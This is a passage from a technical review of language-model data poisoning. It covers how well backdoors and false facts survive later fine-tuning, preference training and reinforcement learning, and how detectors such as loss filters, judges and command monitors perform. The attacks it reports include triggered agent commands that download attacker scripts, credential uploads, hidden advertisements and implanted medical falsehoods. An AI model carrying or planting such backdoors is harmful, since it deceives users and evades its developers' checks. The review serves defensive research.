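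A ratio also doesn't show how well the attack worked before cleaning. Cui and colleagues planted one backdoor in a small Llama model by editing its weights. It worked 49% of the time before cleaning and 53% after, which they list as 100% persistence. The success rate of a backdoor planted in the same model through poisoned data fell from 100% to 77%, so its persistence was lower, but it still worked more often than the edited one.

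### Correct data on the same task

Cui and colleagues poisoned SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences that a model labels as positive or negative. The poisoning was meant to make the model refuse to answer when a trigger followed the sentence. They then trained each poisoned model on clean examples from the same dataset, as a cautious developer might. Finally, they trained it on programming and school mathematics, with some clean film reviews mixed in.

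One study compared three kinds of trigger: a fixed string of rare tokens, a string optimised to be easy to learn, and a string optimised to survive later training.

| Model | Trigger | Success at first (%) | After cleaning (%) | After the other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Simple | 100 | 70 | Below 30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy to learn | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Built to last | 100 | 100 | 99 |
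| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Simple | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Easy to learn | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Built to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Simple | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Easy to learn | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Built to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cleaning almost eliminated the simple trigger in two of the three models. The backdoor that fell to 0% had worked less than half the time before cleaning, which makes that result less impressive. In the smallest model, the simple trigger still worked on 70% of prompts after cleaning. This difference can't be attributed to model size alone, because the trigger was 3 tokens long in the smallest model and 10 and 15 in the others.

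The triggers built to last survived every test, including when the researchers reversed the order of the two training stages and when the later data used five grades of sentiment instead of two. But the attacker in this study trains the whole model and then publishes it, so the simple triggers probably better indicate what someone who can only add data could achieve.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-learn trigger worked 4% of the time after cleaning but 17% of the time after the programming and mathematics training, although none of the added data was poisoned. The rise may be chance, or cleaning may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

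### Training on other tasks

Cui and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated data alone by repeating the last stage without film reviews, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the trigger designed to persist. The backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary film reviews also fell, from 94% to 81%, so the model was forgetting the task as well as the backdoor.

Measures against forgetting protected both the model's accuracy and the backdoor. With clean film reviews mixed in, accuracy recovered to 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the model's weights also kept the backdoor at 100% and accuracy at 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems instead of 46%. Developers who try to preserve a model's old skills may therefore preserve a planted behaviour too. This applies to a trigger designed to last, since simpler triggers mostly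 faded even with film reviews in the data.

The attack that hid advertisements in chemistry reasoning also survived unrelated training. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model for three more passes on a set of new, clean reasoning examples the same size as the poisoned dataset. The attack success rate fell from 81% to 80%, a difference of one test question.

They also report a rate of 83% after training on the new examples combined with the original dataset. That dataset included the poison, so this run trained the model further on the planted behaviour and can't show whether the behaviour persists.

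Chaudhari and colleagues don't name the behaviour they tested here. It was probably an advertisement, because the starting rate is close to the one for the invented textbook and far above those for the two false concepts. General reasoning examples would seldom ask for a textbook recommendation, so training on them would probably do little to remove the behaviour. A false idea about aromaticity might fade faster if the new data included correct chemistry.

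### Preference training

After ordinary fine-tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the start of this stage. For a prompt *x*, a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, the loss is

L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log( p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

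where p_ref is the frozen copy, β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as probability moves from the worse answer to the better one. If the model is poisoned, the frozen copy is poisoned too, and only the pairs in the data can push the model away from it.

This training appeared to remove a backdoor completely in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed refusals of harmful requests. Adding a trigger phrase to 90 of these requests (2%) and replacing the refusals with compliant answers made the models comply with over 90% of triggered requests. After DPO on clean data, the rate was near zero in every model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement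 learning that rewards answers a separate model scores highly, had the same effect.

The clean preference data consisted of conversations about harmful requests, the same kind of request the backdoor exploited. In that respect, the training resembled fine-tuning on clean data from the attacked task, though none of the data contained the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because it returned when they also poisoned the preference data. Their strongest evidence comes from PPO. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on a model with no earlier backdoor, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor that had seemed to be gone. The DPO evidence is harder to interpret because poisoned preference data could plant the backdoor on its own. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, while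 poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ.

In another of their experiments, however, the old backdoor largely failed to return when a clean DPO stage came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO stage. Near-removal therefore seems possible, at least for this backdoor.

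Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that clean safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on large amounts of malicious data, whereas 90 poisoned examples were enough for Sanderson and colleagues to plant a behaviour. The amount of poison might explain the disagreement, though the models and planted behaviours also differed.

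Chaudhari and colleagues also tested DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

| Training | Attack success rate (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset only | 60 | 32.0 | 63.8 |
| One pass of DPO | 56 | 31.3 | 61.8 |
| Two passes of DPO | 51 | 30.3 | 51.2 |

The model kept most of the planted behaviour. The 9-point drop could be due to chance, because with 100 test questions it is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the drop is real, a general loss of ability could explain it, since the second pass also lowered the model's MATH-500 score by more than 10 points.

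### A backdoor that begins in pre-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned models through more stages of later training than any other study here. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. This later training consisted of about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

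The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters (billions) | At least 1 of 32 answers, after fine-tuning (%) | At least 1 of 32, after all stages (%) | Single answer, after fine-tuning (%) | Single answer, after all stages (%) |
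|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| File path | 4 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 4 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The paper's main figure, 92.7%, is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the malicious command. The rate for a single answer was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues justify the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Both figures measure whether the model wrote the command, not whether a computer ran it.

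With the rare string, the backdoor's successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts. The command appeared in 1.8% of single answers. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce it, about 44% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 answers, but only 10.5% did.

Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the path backdoor in the largest model. Persistence is better measured from the end of fine-tuning than from the end of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test could not bring out what it had learned. The rate was only 30.2% then and later rose to 92.7%, so using it as the baseline would give an absurd result.

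The poisoned models never wrote the command in answer to a standard set of 300 terminal requests without a trigger, and unpoisoned models never wrote it at all. But the file-path test used requests to set up software, sometimes with a remote script, and a download command is a natural answer to such requests. The trigger-free controls that Hu and colleagues describe were ordinary terminal tasks, not setup requests with a different path, so some of the 92.7% might be a response to setup requests in general. This difference between the tests also makes it hard to say how much better the path is as a trigger than the rare string.

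The form of the poison made a large difference. In the runs above, the poisoned texts were ordinary documents, such as a note on a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the researchers instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the final rate for the path trigger in the largest model was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the documents. They attribute this to clean conversations overwriting a learned way of responding more easily than a learned fact. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The poisoned conversations led to almost no malicious commands at any stage, so the model may never have learned the behaviour from them. The documents also came in more styles than the conversations, 50 compared with 20.

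Persistence also depended on the amount of poison. In single runs with the rare string, 0.1% poison left a final rate of 20.0% in 32 answers, while 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, left 1.4%.

### False facts after alignment training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether false facts survive further training, a case closer to the typhoid example than any backdoor. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again poisoning 0.1% of the data. They then applied fine-tuning and DPO, using clean conversations about general and safety topics.

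The factual part of the test used 50 false comparisons, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. Another 50 comparisons favoured one company's product over a competitor's. Each comparison had 50 differently worded questions, 40 for poisoning and 10 for testing. The poisoned texts were short conversations that contained no trigger and in which the assistant gave the answer the attacker wanted.

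The attack succeeded on a test question *x* if

p( false answer | x ) > p( true answer | x )

The poisoned models preferred the false answer more often than unpoisoned ones did, both after fine-tuning and after DPO. Zhang and colleagues show the size of the increase only in a chart, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. They also published a response that the 7-billion-parameter model generated after all its training. It states that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gives false areas for both.

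The researchers call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after alignment training, so a small remnant of the effect counts as much as complete survival. They did not measure the false beliefs numerically before alignment, so nobody can calculate what share of the original effect remained.

Several features of the test probably made survival easier. If the poison was divided evenly among the comparisons, each had about a million tokens of false text, which is at the lower end of the range in which synthetic documents usually implanted a belief. The models also had little knowledge to counteract it, scoring 21 to 25% on a set of hard science questions, about what guessing would give. The alignment data probably contained few corrections about mountains or animals, so the test shows that false facts can survive unrelated training but doesn't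 show whether they can survive correction.

The study's other attacks show why researchers need to measure a backdoor's effect before the later training. A trigger that made the model write gibberish survived in up to 100% of cases, and poisoning even 0.001% of the data was enough for a clear effect. A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after alignment, because the models had never learned to produce coherent harmful answers. Researchers who saw only the final score could have wrongly concluded that alignment training had removed the backdoor.

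### False rationales and other open cases

None of these five studies trained a model on wrong answers backed by false reasons. The fever and inflammation scores reported earlier for medical rationale poisoning all come from models tested straight after the poisoned training, so they don't measure whether the change survives further training. The same is true of the results for diverted mathematical reasoning and for medical questions with wrong answers but no reasons.

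For facts implanted with synthetic documents, the nearest evidence comes from the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with factual-sounding text. The backdoor lasted well through further training, but its rule did not contradict anything the model had already learned. A claim that cakes bake at 450 °F conflicts with correct recipes, and later training data could easily include some.

To test whether the medical attack persists, researchers could give the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one the same further training, once with correct fever questions and once with unrelated medical ones. The backdoor results suggest that the fever questions would repair more of the damage, but the effect of a false explanation might respond differently to further training than a trigger does. The existing test set is also too small, because a model that kept half of the damage would answer only seven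 or eight fewer questions correctly than a fully repaired one.

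## Finding the poison in the data or in the trained model

Someone who suspects poison can inspect the training data before fine-tuning or the model afterwards. Most filters tested on fine-tuning data missed most of the poison or removed many clean examples too. Inspecting the model works best when the planted behaviour is something a clean model never does, such as uploading a user's credentials. A planted wrong answer about typhoid is harder to detect, because clean models also get medical questions wrong.

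### True positives, false positives and precision

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of all flags that are right. With *P* poisoned and *C* clean examples,

precision = (TPR × P) / (TPR × P + FPR × C)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision depends on how rare the poison is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison and flags only 5% of clean examples. In a dataset with 10 poisoned and 990 clean examples, it flags 9 poisoned and about 50 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%.

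Most detectors give each example a score, and the defender chooses the cut-off. A looser cut-off catches more poison but also flags more clean data. Random flagging is a useful baseline because it flags the same percentage of poisoned and clean examples, so its precision equals the poison's share of the dataset.

### Filtering by loss or perplexity

A false example should surprise a model that knows the truth, so its next-token loss should be high. Perplexity expresses the same surprise per token. If a response of *T* tokens has a total loss of L,

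perplexity = exp( L / T )

In 2023, Wan and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned examples by removing those with the highest loss. They trained a model for two passes over data that included 100 mislabelled "James Bond" examples, then ranked all the examples by loss. Removing the top 6.3% removed half the poison. The dataset had about 5,000 clean examples, so roughly one in six of the removed examples was poisoned. Retraining on the remaining data lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.0%.

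The filter's performance depended heavily on how long the model had been fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half the poison. After six passes through the data, they had to discard 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had by then learned the poison. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell when to measure. Stopping the training after two passes reduced the attack's success rate further, to 21.4%, though ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower than after the full ten.

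Those examples had short labels, so a wrong label made up much of the loss. When an explanation follows the answer, the wrong answer has less effect on the average loss per token. For example, if a wrong answer letter has a loss of 3.9 and the right one 0.11, and 39 tokens of explanation follow with an average loss of 0.6 each, the average per token is 0.68 for the false example and 0.59 for the true one. Ordinary variation between examples could easily hide that gap. A false explanation might itself contain surprising tokens, but a language model usually writes it, in fluent prose.

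The hidden advertisements and false concepts in chemistry reasoning were even harder to find this way. Chaudhari and colleagues set a perplexity cut-off that caught 15% of the poisoned reasoning but also removed 18% of the clean reasoning, which is slightly worse than deleting at random.

Influence analysis takes more work. It estimates how much each training example changed the finished model, which requires access to both the data and the weights. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that poisoned examples had unusually high influence in models trained to summarise documents. It combined this analysis with a check on whether each summary matched the meaning of its document. That kind of check can't assess a false medical explanation unless the defender supplies a reliable text to compare it with.

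### Anomaly detectors and general judges

An anomaly detector learns what typical examples look like and flags the examples that differ most from them. A language-model judge reads each example and rates it against written criteria. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested both methods on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones.

The researchers designed their poison to make a model reveal other contributors' training questions, rather than give wrong answers. The prompt in each poisoned example asked for a question on some topic, and the response was a mathematics question. They ran three anomaly detectors on the prompts alone, the responses alone and the two together, and set each to flag 2% of the examples. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison.

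| Detector | Text examined | Precision (%) | True positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, the best anomaly detector | Responses | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| CVDD | Prompts and responses | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Language-model judge | Prompts and responses | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The judge did no better than chance, because its precision was slightly below the share of poisoned data, which was about 2%. Its scores imply that it raised about 240 flags, of which four were correct.

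These figures may not apply to false medical answers. The best detector may have benefited from the form of the poisoned responses, which were questions in a dataset where the other responses were solutions. The false rationales about fever had the same form as the clean examples, so an anomaly detector might do worse on them. A judge might do better, because the rationales contain errors that a model with medical knowledge could detect. Furukawa and Oprea's judge rated relevance, safety and privacy, and their poison contained nothing harmful for it to flag.

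### Judges of reasoning

Chaudhari and colleagues gave their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a task closer to their attack. They asked it to score each piece of reasoning from 1 to 10 for consistency, looking for contradictions and unnecessary digressions, but didn't tell it what the attacker wanted to plant. They tested it on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples.

With a cut-off that flagged 2% of the clean reasoning, the judge caught only 4% of the poison. With one that flagged 14%, it caught 41% of the examples in which the attacker had added a separate passage at the end, but only 18% of those in which a language model had worked the planted content into the chemistry. The test was too small to distinguish that 18% from the 14% that random flagging would catch. The blended poison was hardest to find when the attacker's target was also chemistry, because the planted content then fitted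 its surroundings.

The clean examples covered physics, mathematics, biology and crosswords, while all the poisoned ones were about organic chemistry. Some of the difference in scores could therefore reflect how the judge rates chemistry. A fairer test would include clean chemistry problems.

The main fever dataset has 125 poisoned and 1,300 clean examples. At rates of 18% and 14%, the filter would flag about 22 poisoned examples and 182 clean ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be right. Deleting everything flagged would lower the poison share only from 8.8% to 8.4%, and would also remove clean examples that had been weakening the poison. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates on false medical explanations.

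Flags are more useful if someone reads the flagged examples instead of deleting them. Once a reader confirms that one example about fever is false, the developer can examine every other example about fever. Random spot checks might be enough for this. If a share *s* of a large dataset is poisoned, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples include at least one poisoned one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 8.8% of a dataset is poisoned, reading 50 random examples would give a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned example. A doctor could read 50 short medical answers in an afternoon. At the 1% used in the chemistry attack, the chance falls to 39%, and each example is thousands of tokens long. At the 0.034% that was enough for a backdoor, the chance is under 2%. All these chances would be lower if the reader didn't recognise every poisoned example on sight.

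Some poisoned data looks harmless even to a reader who knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used short, ordinary-looking answers to make models favour a person, country or religion, in some cases only when a trigger was present. The attack survived 11 dataset-level defences, including a judge given an exact description of the method.

### Checking answers and reasons against references

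Checking a dataset against an answer key finds every wrong answer the key covers. This would have exposed the swapped answers in the first fever experiment, because those questions came from a public exam collection. It would not have worked for the questions with false rationales, which were new and had no key.

A developer without an answer key can have a model answer each question and flag every answer in the dataset that differs from the model's. Suppose the model is as accurate as the unpoisoned model in the fever experiments (80% on fever, 82% on the rest) and picks among the wrong options at random. It would flag about 119 of 125 swapped answers, but also about 358 of 2,000 correct ones, so only about one flag in four would mark a swapped answer. A model with 95% accuracy would flag about 123 swapped answers and 100 correct ones. An attacker would choose tempting wrong answers, though,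 and a model might agree with more of them.

Comparing the reasons with a reference is harder, because someone first has to pick out the claims in them. One kind of false explanation for the typhoid question includes the claim that the fever swings widely, which a developer can disprove with a textbook. The other kind includes the claim that recent research has overturned the textbook, which the developer would have to check against current studies.

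In the attacks on chemistry reasoning, the same check would work better against the false concepts than against the advertisements, which were more successful. A textbook contradicts the claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, but not a recommendation for NordVPN, because recommending a product isn't a false statement. The unverified software library is easier to catch, since a developer can compare every library name in the data with a list of approved ones.

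Synthetic documents don't come with an answer to check, but thousands of them repeat the same claim. A developer who grouped the texts by subject would notice 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450 °F, and checking that one claim would expose them all. A few documents scattered through a large collection would be harder to notice. Developers also can't check claims about events more recent than their references, and such claims were among the easiest to plant.

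When a poisoned dataset is an altered copy of a public one, the developer can compare it with the original to find every changed example, including those with correct answers but altered reasoning. This doesn't help if the attacker published the original.

Pre-training datasets are too large for anyone to read, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls full screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues, whose poisoned models had kept their benchmark scores, checked the models' output instead. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a disease and its symptoms.

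Such a screen doesn't depend on how the error got into the model, so it could apply to every strategy that produces a false medical statement. But it can only check facts that the graph contains. It would miss an advertisement, and it can't help a user who sees only an answer letter with no statement to check. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases and warns against treating benchmark scores as the main sign of safety.

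### Accuracy by subject

Breaking a test score down by subject can reveal damage that doesn't show in the overall score, as long as the developer compares the suspect model with one trained the same way on trusted data.

The difficulty is that the developer doesn't know which subject to suspect. If someone tests 20 subjects and treats a result as suspicious at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model is

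1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the tests are independent. Allowing for 20 comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.0. The fall of 8.2 points on fever, with only 183 questions, was about 1.8. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of that size, a developer would need around 840 questions on each subject, or nearly 17,000 in all. The entire test set in that study has 3,426.

A test that records which wrong answers the model gives might need fewer questions, but it would work only for a directed attack, not for 125 unrelated falsehoods.

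*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses how to audit models for poison confined to particular tasks. Thota and Nilizadeh tested another kind of audit, which needs neither the weights nor the training data. Their poisoned summarisation models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones to changes in the input that preserved its meaning. An auditor would still need to know how sensitive a clean model is, and a medical model trained to give a few false answers might not show this increased sensitivity.

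### Traces in a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that comparing the activations of the original and fine-tuned models can reveal what the model was fine-tuned on, even when they process unrelated text. The method requires both models' weights but not the training data.

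The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations of the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference

δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( h_tuned(i, j) − h_original(i, j) ), summed over the N samples

where *h*(*i*, *j*) is the list of activations at position *j* of sample *i*. They interpreted δ in two ways. One method translated it into the words it most resembles. The other added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which pushed the output towards the style and subject of the training data.

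The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including 20 trained on synthetic documents about false facts and several trained on bad medical or financial advice. An automated investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5 received the two kinds of results and could also question both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only question the models, and the specific details more than 30 times as well.

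The method can identify the subject of the training data without showing which claims are false. For one small model trained on false baking facts, it produced words such as "Culinary", and the investigator concluded that the training had concerned technical cooking instruction. A second model graded that description 3 out of 5. The description would give a developer good reason to investigate if they had ordered a legal assistant, but they would learn nothing from it if they had ordered a cooking model. The developer could then use truth probes to test individual claims, but would have to guess which ones to test.

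The trace also depends on the training examples having something in common. The researchers consider it a form of overfitting, in which the model learns what all the examples share and carries it into unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well.

This seriously limits poison detection, because poison is normally a small part of a mixed dataset. In the main fever dataset, more than 90% of the examples were correct medical examples about other subjects. The average difference would probably show that the data was about medicine, which the developer already knows. Comparing the suspect model with one trained on trusted medical data might isolate the fever examples, but the study's main comparison was with the original model.

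### Catching a planted command

A detector can look for credential uploads to find the backdoor in Pallakonda and colleagues' study, because a clean model has no reason to upload credentials. Reading the model's replies doesn't help, because the poisoned models almost never mentioned the upload. The untouched model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies when the researchers placed the command in its conversation. The researchers therefore tested methods that examine commands or weights.

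One runtime monitor checks each command before the computer runs it. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels the command safe, suspicious or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around every critical command and decides whether the user's request justified it. The test included 10,007 commands.

| Monitor | Malicious commands caught (%) | Legitimate commands flagged (%) | Average delay (milliseconds) |
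|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 16.35 | 4 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100 | 1.73 | 520 |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100 | 0.67 | 1,990 |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 |

The smallest judge cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had caught. Every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the 100% detection rate shows that context didn't hide this command, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks. The false positive rates are more informative because the legitimate commands varied widely. Even with a false positive rate of 1.73%, if one command in 1,000 were malicious, about 17 legitimate commands would trigger an alarm for each malicious one.

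Another method tries to make the backdoor misfire by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours the most likely tokens when it writes. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than another at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at temperature 2. The researchers gave the models ordinary requests without the trigger. The poisoned models issued the upload command in at most 0.6% of cases at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, and in 2 to 4% at temperature 2. A clean model never issued it in 12,000 trials.

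At a misfire rate of 2%, 100 requests would have an 87% chance of producing the command at least once. The researchers recognised the command because they had written it, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to recognise a malicious command among the strange output that high temperatures produce. The researchers suggest using the monitor's classifier for this but haven't tested the combination on other commands.

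The third method measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. It compares the distribution of values in each weight matrix before and after training, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Among models with 4 billion parameters, the highest statistic for any matrix was 0.0067 in the poisoned model and 0.0030 in a clean one trained with the same settings. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

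No fixed threshold would work here, because the larger clean model had moved further than the smaller poisoned one. For each suspect model, the auditor needs a clean model trained the same way, which requires knowing how the publisher trained the suspect and having similar clean data. A dishonest publisher could misstate the training settings, and the researchers haven't tested how much difference that would make.

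Benchmarks did not reliably distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the poisoned and clean 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, the poisoned models did better. These tests contain no trigger, so they mostly measure how the model behaves while the backdoor is inactive.

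None of the three successful methods transfers easily to detecting false medical beliefs. These beliefs involve no forbidden command to intercept, and high temperatures make clean models give wrong answers too. The weight comparison might still work, but poisoned examples made up about half the training data in this study, far more than in the medical attack.

### Which methods suit which strategy

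The table compares the methods with the strategies they would have to detect. None of the studies above tested the combinations marked "untested", though other work may have.

| Method | Wrong answers alone | Many documents asserting one claim | Wrong answers with false reasons | Altered reasoning, correct answers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or perplexity | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed | Removed half the poison |
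| Language-model judge | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weak | Failed on Phantom Transfer |
| Answer key | Should work if a key exists | No answers to check | Should work if a key exists | Can't work | Works only if answers are wrong |
| Claims checked against references | Only the answer can be checked | Untested | Untested | Untested, and can't catch advertisements | Untested |
| Accuracy by subject | No fall to detect | Untested | Borderline on fever | Can't reveal advertisements | Can't reveal an inactive backdoor |
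| Activation differences | Untested | Often revealed the subject | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| High-temperature sampling | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Worked for one command |
| Monitoring commands | No commands to check | No commands to check | No commands to check | Untested on the unsafe library | Worked for one command |

The most important gap is in the column on false reasons. Filling it would take little work, because Xie and colleagues already have poisoned and clean medical examples in the same format. Researchers could have a judge check each explanation, once with a medical reference and once without, and report both error rates. They should include correct explanations about fever, so that the judge can't succeed by flagging everything that mentions fever.
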